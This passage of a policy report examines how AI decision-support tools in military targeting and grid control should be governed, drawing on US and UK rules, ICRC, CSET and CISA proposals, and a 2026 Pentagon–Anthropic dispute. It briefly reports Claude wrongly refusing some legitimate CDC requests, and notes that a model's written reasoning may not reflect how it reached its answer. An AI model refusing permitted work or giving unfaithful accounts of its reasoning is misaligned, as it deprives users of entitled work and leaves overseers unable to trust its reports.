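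The directive covers some decision support, but only as part of a weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, show them to the operator and help set priorities, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. Separate software that recommends a building from a database is not a weapon system on an ordinary reading, even if its recommendation leads to a missile strike an hour later. On that reading, Maven would fall outside the directive unless the military made it part of a weapon system.

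Even if the military did connect them, human approval could keep the combined system in the semi-autonomous category. The directive's general requirement for human judgement would still apply. But if automation bias led an operator to approve everything within seconds, that would not automatically trigger the senior review, because the review depends on what the weapon can do by design.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, also requires the defence department to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework could cover a language model inside targeting software, but testing the model would not determine how much evidence a person should see before approving a target.

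The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), explicitly covers decision support. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images and software that develops courses of action. The policy applies at every level of autonomy. Staff must clearly identify the systems as AI-based and state when they have used AI to make a product such as a document or an image.

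When AI advises an operator, staff should identify the other sources of information and where they come from, to understand how much the AI may influence the operator. They should include that influence in the overall risk analysis. In the Minab school case, this would at least have prompted staff to ask whether any source was independent of the old database, but listing the sources would not have made anyone look at them.

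The policy also assigns responsibility beyond the operator. The MoD requires its governance chain to identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the accuracy of training data, and to state who is accountable for the system's use in each setting. It gives special attention to AI used in the physical use of force ("kinetic effects"). Projects with high ethical risks may need approval from ministers.

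JSP 936 is internal policy rather than a statute, so a person harmed by a strike could not sue simply because staff had ignored it. In it, the MoD accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual output and relies on testing to establish how well the system performs overall, whereas the ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge the outputs they receive. Testing could show that a system identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, but the officer would still need other evidence about the vehicle on the screen.

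### Label, influence or ability to review

These rules use different tests to separate advice from decisions, and some combine more than one.

| Test | Where it matters most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label: what role the designers give the system | Directive 3000.09 | People may approve everything without changing the label |
| Influence: how far the output determines the outcome | Article 22 after the SCHUFA ruling; the Article 6(3) exemption; JSP 936 | Agreement can look like influence |
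| Ability to review: whether a person can check the output | US medical software; the ICRC's view of targeting | People who can check may not do so, or may check badly |

Labels are practical because officials can apply them before anyone uses a system, and manufacturers know in advance which approvals they need. The AI Act relies partly on labels for this reason, and a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider gives it. But a label may not match how the system is used. A transmission company could label its switching software "advisory only" and still reprimand every operator who didn't follow its recommendations.

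Influence is closer to what matters to the person affected, though it is hard to measure. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions usually matched the recommendation, but they matched it nearly as often when the judge had not seen it. A court that looked only at how often the decisions matched the recommendation would have greatly overestimated its effect.

Most courts will never have evidence from a randomised trial, so presumptions like the one in the SCHUFA cases are a reasonable substitute. They place the burden of proof on the organisations that hold the records. An army or a grid company can also produce evidence, by comparing what staff decide with and without the software in exercises.

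An influence test can also miss dangerous systems. A medical alert that doctors usually ignore has little influence on average, but it may do serious harm when they do follow it. A collision warning, by contrast, determines nearly everything a pilot does in response, as regulators intended. Strong influence is a reason to regulate an output carefully, but it does not by itself mean that people should rely on the output less.

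The ability to review an output matters only if people have the time and evidence to use it. Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft experiment had opened all the readings that would have exposed the error. They would have passed a test based only on whether the evidence was available. The FDA's test is more demanding because the agency also considers time, and the same reasoning would apply to targeting. An officer in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name had the authority to reject the target but too little time to review it properly.

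## How such workflows should be governed in defence and critical infrastructure

How long an officer has for a review depends mostly on superiors, who decide how many names arrive each day, how many people check them and what evidence those people can see. Most rules researchers and governments now propose for decision-support systems concern such choices, which organisations make before anyone sees a recommendation.

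### What the main proposals would change

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that only makes recommendations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote its 2025 recommendations for commanders, who could adopt many of them without a new directive. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a report from the University of Southern Denmark, is addressed to armed forces, developers and the governments that negotiate international rules. The ICRC added its own conclusions to the report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

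The main document for infrastructure is the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as dams, waterworks and power grids.

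| Proposal | Who would act | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Commanders | They set when and where staff may use a system; operators in lethal operations pass an exam; units renew a certificate regularly; a designated officer records AI incidents |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The Pentagon | A named person answers for each engagement; people review every AI-generated target at every stage; lawyers review the software; suppliers meet new standards |
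| ICRC | Armed forces and developers | Users can challenge an output and check it against another source, and have time to do so |
| Nadibaidze and colleagues | Armed forces, developers and states | Regular audits measure what people contribute; limits apply to the pace of attacks in populated areas; states agree on norms, standards or both |
| CISA | Infrastructure companies | They list and log their AI components, restrict AI control without a person, and go back to older systems if performance falls too low |

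All five recommend training, although Skitka's experiment gives little reason to expect it to help much. CSET's version is more promising because it includes an exam, which can test how operators respond to a wrong recommendation as well as what they know about the risk.

Reviewing every target at every stage would take a lot of staff time. With six stages and ten minutes per review, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for "careful" review but do not say how long it should take, so a force could comply with a very brief review at each stage.

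The CISA guidance distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that changes the controls. Advice can go through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI adjusts the controls itself, the agencies want safety limits and points at which a person must step in, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible falsehoods. Language models have improved a great deal in the year since, so that judgement may not last, but any model that makes mistakes could still cause a problem that grows before operators notice it.

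### Outputs, owners and thresholds

None of the five proposals is a complete system, but an organisation could assemble one from their parts. The organisation might begin with a register that lists every output, who receives it and what happens next. This guards against a prediction or recommendation becoming a decision without anyone deciding that it should. If engineers connect the grid software directly to a substation, the entry for "split the busbar" has to change from "goes to the operator" to "takes effect at once", and somebody has to approve the change.

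CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and of other equipment that depends on them. A register of outputs is more detailed, because one component may send a forecast to one team and an instruction to another. The register should also include predictions that people entered by hand, such as identifications in a targeting database, with the source and date of each.

Each decision also needs a named owner, so that nobody can assume somebody else checked it. The shift operator owns the order to switch but did not set the threshold or maintain the weather model, so those tasks need named owners too.

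Someone with the authority to weigh the two kinds of mistake should be responsible for the threshold. Otherwise, a city's blackout risk may depend on the supplier's default setting. A grid company's management can set the costs used to calculate the 5% threshold and show them to its regulator. In targeting, a probability cannot replace the commander's legal judgement about civilian harm, but a senior authority can set the minimum evidence for a nomination, such as a recent image from a source independent of the database.

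CSET wants forces to be able to adapt the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. That flexibility is useful, but a commander under pressure may be tempted to accept weaker evidence to keep the list long. A simple safeguard would be to let commanders tighten the standard of evidence immediately but require approval from a higher level to loosen it.

### Tests of people and software together

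Tests of a model alone can be misleading, because people change how they work when the model improves. Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong and staff stop 60% of those, so 0.8% of all recommendations lead to wrong actions. If an update halves the error rate to 1%, but staff come to trust the system and stop only 10% of its errors, that figure rises to 0.9%, even though the supplier would report a large improvement.

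The organisation has to run exercises in which some AI outputs are deliberately wrong, and count both the errors its staff catch and the correct outputs they reject. The planted errors should include difficult ones, such as an outdated record that agrees with everything else on the screen.

A short exercise proves little. If staff miss a share m of wrong outputs, the chance that they catch all n in a test is

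(1 − m)^n.

Operators who catch all of 20 planted errors could still be missing about 14% of errors in general, because a group with that miss rate would pass the test 5% of the time. To rule out a miss rate above about 5% with the same confidence, they would have to catch all of 60. One operator could not do that in an afternoon, but a company could combine the results of a whole control room over a year. CSET's repeated certification of units would let an army do the same.

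Even a long test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought of, and the ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate in testing. An organisation therefore needs to keep checking a system after it goes into use, and to decide in advance under what conditions it will switch the system off.

CISA recommends such thresholds for returning to non-AI systems but leaves the numbers to each company. In the control room, engineers could collect 200 cases in which the model gave an 8% chance of an overload and rerun them in the simulator without any switching. If the model is well calibrated, about 16 should overload. If the cases are also independent, more than 25 would overload only about 1% of the time. The company could agree beforehand to suspend the forecasts if more than 25 did. Overloads tend to cluster on the same hot days, so in practice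 the company would need cases from many different days.

### A limit on volume

A limit on the number of cases keeps the review time for each one from shrinking as the list grows. Four reviewers who each work six hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each target can review 48 targets a day. If two people must review each target separately, the team can handle 24. A commander who wants 100 has to find more reviewers, start earlier or drop the least important targets.

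A minimum review time does not work by itself, because a tired officer can open a file and wait for the time to pass. Combined with a limit on the number of files, it at least removes the reason to hurry. Planted errors would then show whether officers were using the time to check the files.

Nadibaidze and colleagues think a general limit on the speed of targeting would be hard or even unrealistic to impose, given current military trends. They call for limits in particular settings, especially cities. Limits could also differ between targets that staff prepare in advance and those that have just appeared. Limiting the speed of attacks on prepared targets would do little to hinder a force unless it wanted to attack everything at once.

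### Records, incidents and practice without the software

After a mistake, investigators need to know what the decision owner saw, how old the evidence was, which options the software left out and which version of the model was running. CISA recommends that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Otherwise, a log entry that "the control room" opened a switch may not show whether a person there decided to open it.

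In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Pentagon to keep the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. This reasoning could help an investigator find a false assumption, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer. They also ask suppliers for reasoning that is "faithful" as well as readable, but nobody can yet guarantee that it is faithful. A record of the inputs and what appeared on the screen is more dependable.

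Incident reports should include mistakes that someone caught. A reviewer who removes a school from a target list has found an error in the database, and the error will return in the next list unless the report reaches the people who maintain the database. The analyst's note about Minab did not reach them. CSET proposes that a designated officer in each unit document such faults, on the model of existing military programmes for reporting accidents.

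Staff must also be able to work when the software fails. CISA recommends training operators to check AI outputs against other instruments, such as voltage or vibration sensors, and against their own senses. Companies should also cover AI failures in their emergency plans, including how to bypass the system. A control room could run one simulated shift a month without its overload adviser. The exercise would maintain operators' skills and show how much the adviser contributes.

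### What to put in the contract

An organisation can do much of this only if its supplier cooperates. CISA advises infrastructure companies to negotiate contracts that disclose every AI feature in a product and let the customer switch them off. Suppliers should also tell customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice. Because some equipment needs a connection to the supplier's cloud, companies should ask whether a product can run without one.

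The same agencies give a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in the equipment's effectiveness, and it also requires false alarms to be rare. These terms are sensible, but none measures how often maintenance staff would notice a wrong prediction. A buyer could add such a measure by making payment depend partly on a test of staff and software working together.

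### The parts applied to two tools

The numbers in this table are invented, and real ones would depend on the organisation.

| Part | Grid overload adviser | Target-nomination system |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The forecast and the switching plan go to the shift operator; neither takes effect alone | Each identification has a source and a date; nominations go to targeting staff |
| Owners | Shift operator for the order; head of operations for the threshold | Commander for the attack; intelligence chief for the target record |
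| Threshold | 5%, with the costs open to the regulator | A recent image from an independent source |
| Joint test | Simulated shifts with some unsafe plans | Exercises with outdated records and civilian sites |
| Volume and time | One plan an afternoon, ready an hour before it starts | 24 prepared targets a day, with two reviewers for each |
| Records | Forecast, meter readings, options and order | Images seen, time spent, objections and model version |
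| Fallback | Manual switching and ordinary contingency analysis | A shorter list that staff compile by hand |
| Incidents | Missed overloads and rejected plans | Civilian harm and rejected nominations |
| Contract | Works without the supplier's cloud | Supplier reports known faults and allows outside tests |

The fallback for targeting is a real military disadvantage because a shorter target list means fewer attacks. The fallback for the grid is the way operators worked until recently, and its main cost is money.

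### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers adopt flawed systems while the blame falls on the people overseeing them.

Much of the experimental evidence supports him. People told to check an aid often did not, and reviewers of AI-written commands stopped few of the dangerous ones. So an army could fill in every row of the table above and still approve every nomination.

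Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Testing officers and the system together, with some outputs deliberately wrong, provides the kind of evidence Green's first stage requires. These tests answer his objection only if failure has consequences. If a unit's officers catch only a third of the planted errors, the force has to reduce the volume of outputs, restrict the system to easier cases or stop using it. A policy that sends the officers on another training course instead would be an example of what Green criticises.

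His second stage is harder to apply in defence. A grid company can defend its threshold at a public hearing, but an army that published the kinds of target its software misses would help the enemy. A committee of legislators with security clearance could review the results instead, though this is weaker than public review because the committee depends on the military for much of its information. A government could still publish the rules themselves, such as who owns a decision and how long a review must take, since they contain few secrets.

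### Operators who take the blame

Naming an owner also creates a danger that this person will be blamed unfairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what the system did.

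One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects that attention focused on them rather than on the people who designed the control room, or the managers who told workers to cut corners when testing valves and left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks.

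Naming a decision owner could make it easier for investigators to blame that person for failures that others caused. The owner might also follow bad advice to avoid blame, as in the model of operators who fear being blamed for ignoring a warning. Naming separate owners for the threshold, the data and the workload reduces both problems. After an accident, investigators would ask whether the operator had the time, evidence and authority to decide differently. If not, whoever had withheld them would be held accountable.

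Dividing responsibility among six owners creates a risk that each will blame the other five. The commander's legal duties must therefore remain in place regardless of what is recorded in the register. A commander can be responsible for an attack while other people are responsible for the schedule that made it hard to check.

### When delay costs lives

Commanders may object that a missile launcher can fire while officers are still looking at photographs. They are right about some targets, which a rough calculation can identify.

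Suppose 2% of identifications are wrong and an extra check would catch half of those errors, preventing one wrong attack per hundred identifications. If a wrongly identified barracks would have 100 civilians inside, the check saves one life on average. A barracks will still be there in an hour, so the delay does almost no harm. A vehicle that looks like a launcher might have three civilians in it, so the check saves 0.03 lives on average. If there is a 20% chance that a real launcher will escape during the check and kill four people, the delay causes about 0.8 deaths on average.

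The calculation suggests that a single rule for all targets would be a mistake, though it counts every life equally and depends on guesses that a force could replace with its own figures. An exception for urgent targets is reasonable, provided that somebody records each use. Those records would also show if a force overused the exception, for example by declaring half of its prepared target list urgent.

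The ICRC points out that slowing down is a recognised military technique. It cites a 2016 US Army handbook on preventing civilian casualties, which discusses "tactical patience", meaning waiting until the situation is clearer. Patience can also serve a military purpose, because an attack on a misidentified building wastes a missile and leaves the enemy unharmed.

### Why the grid is easier to govern

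Attackers threaten defence and critical infrastructure in different ways. An enemy in war will move, hide and imitate civilians, so the ICRC expects training data to go out of date quickly. In critical infrastructure, hackers may try to deceive a forecasting model, and CISA recommends that companies send data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network.

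CSET makes a related distinction between predictions based on physical laws and predictions about people. Engineers can calculate how much current a line will carry after a switch opens, but military analysts have no comparable law for predicting what an enemy commander will do, and data on past wars are scarce. A grid company can therefore measure its model's calibration within months, while an army may never be able to.

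Grid companies usually answer to an outside regulator that can demand records and impose penalties. Armed forces largely inspect themselves, and secrecy makes it hard for legislators, courts and journalists to check those inspections. Some secrecy is justified in both sectors, since network diagrams could help a saboteur and target lists could help an enemy. A regulator can still read a company's confidential files without publishing them, but few armed forces have an outside inspector with similar access.

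The fastest events happen on the power grid, though one might expect them in defence. Much of the targeting on the first day of a planned war concerns buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

### Treaty or standards

When Nadibaidze and colleagues wrote in late 2024, UN debates on regulation concentrated on autonomous weapons and left out decision-support systems, which only advise. They want these systems included and suggest legally binding norms, standards that develop from military practice, or both.

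A treaty could bind rivals at the same time, so no force would have to slow down alone. However, it would be slow to negotiate and hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they cannot see how long an officer looked at a photograph, and a state could falsify its logs.

Officers and engineers could write operational standards much sooner and in more detail, and revise them as the software changes, but nobody has to follow them. Standards based on what armed forces do could also approve bad practices, such as brief checks, if those become normal.

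In aviation, the rule that pilots follow their collision-avoidance system over the controller grew out of accidents and near misses, and later became binding. Such a rule would be harder to develop for war, because states at war have fewer common interests and hide most of the evidence, whereas every airline wants to avoid collisions and radar records what each aircraft did.

Legal reviews of weapons are already a partial substitute. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to review the legality of new weapons, means or methods of warfare. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that these reviews should cover decision-support software because it can be part of how a force fights, although states have no common procedure for conducting them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require such reviews in its own directive.

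If states negotiate, a short treaty would probably be easier to agree on than a detailed one. A short treaty could require states to name a decision owner, keep records and investigate civilian deaths. Review times and evidence thresholds could go into separate standards, which would have to change as often as the software.

### May a supplier limit how its model is used?

A contract can also restrict how the customer uses a model. Such restrictions led to a legal dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon had used in classified work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous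 warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a conservative think tank, supports the government on practical grounds, arguing that commanders cannot be certain what they will be able to do with essential software if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

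The restrictions existed only in the contract. According to the court, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see directly how the military used the model. This gives less reason to fear that the company could stop an operation halfway through, but it also limits the protection the restrictions provided. Refusals that developers train into a model, by contrast, can interrupt a user's work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

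After Anthropic refused the final demand, the government declared it a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August 2026, the California court held that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon had also made a second designation under a different statute, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk.

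In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. It had not decided by 20 November. CCIA, an industry association, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for creating uncertainty for other contractors.

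The lawsuits are more about the penalty than the restrictions. The California judge wrote that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the government, but neither point settles what a good contract should contain.

Anthropic's two restrictions are based on different kinds of reasons, so a contract could treat them differently. The restriction on models selecting targets alone depends partly on a technical question, whether the model is reliable enough, and the supplier may know more about that than the customer. The parties could agree on a test and lift the restriction if the model passed. No test can settle whether a government should watch its own citizens on a large scale, because that is a political question. A legislature has a better claim to decide it than a company or a defence department, but until it does,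 a supplier that objects can only bargain or refuse to sell.

The dispute also shows why buyers need a fallback. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so any team that relied on Claude had to find and test a replacement in that time. A new model may make different mistakes, and officers who had learned the old model's weaknesses would have to learn the new one's.

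On an ordinary reading, neither restriction would have applied to a system that nominates a target and waits for an officer's approval. The more relevant contract terms for that system require the supplier to disclose known faults, keep usable records and let outsiders test the software together with the people who rely on it.
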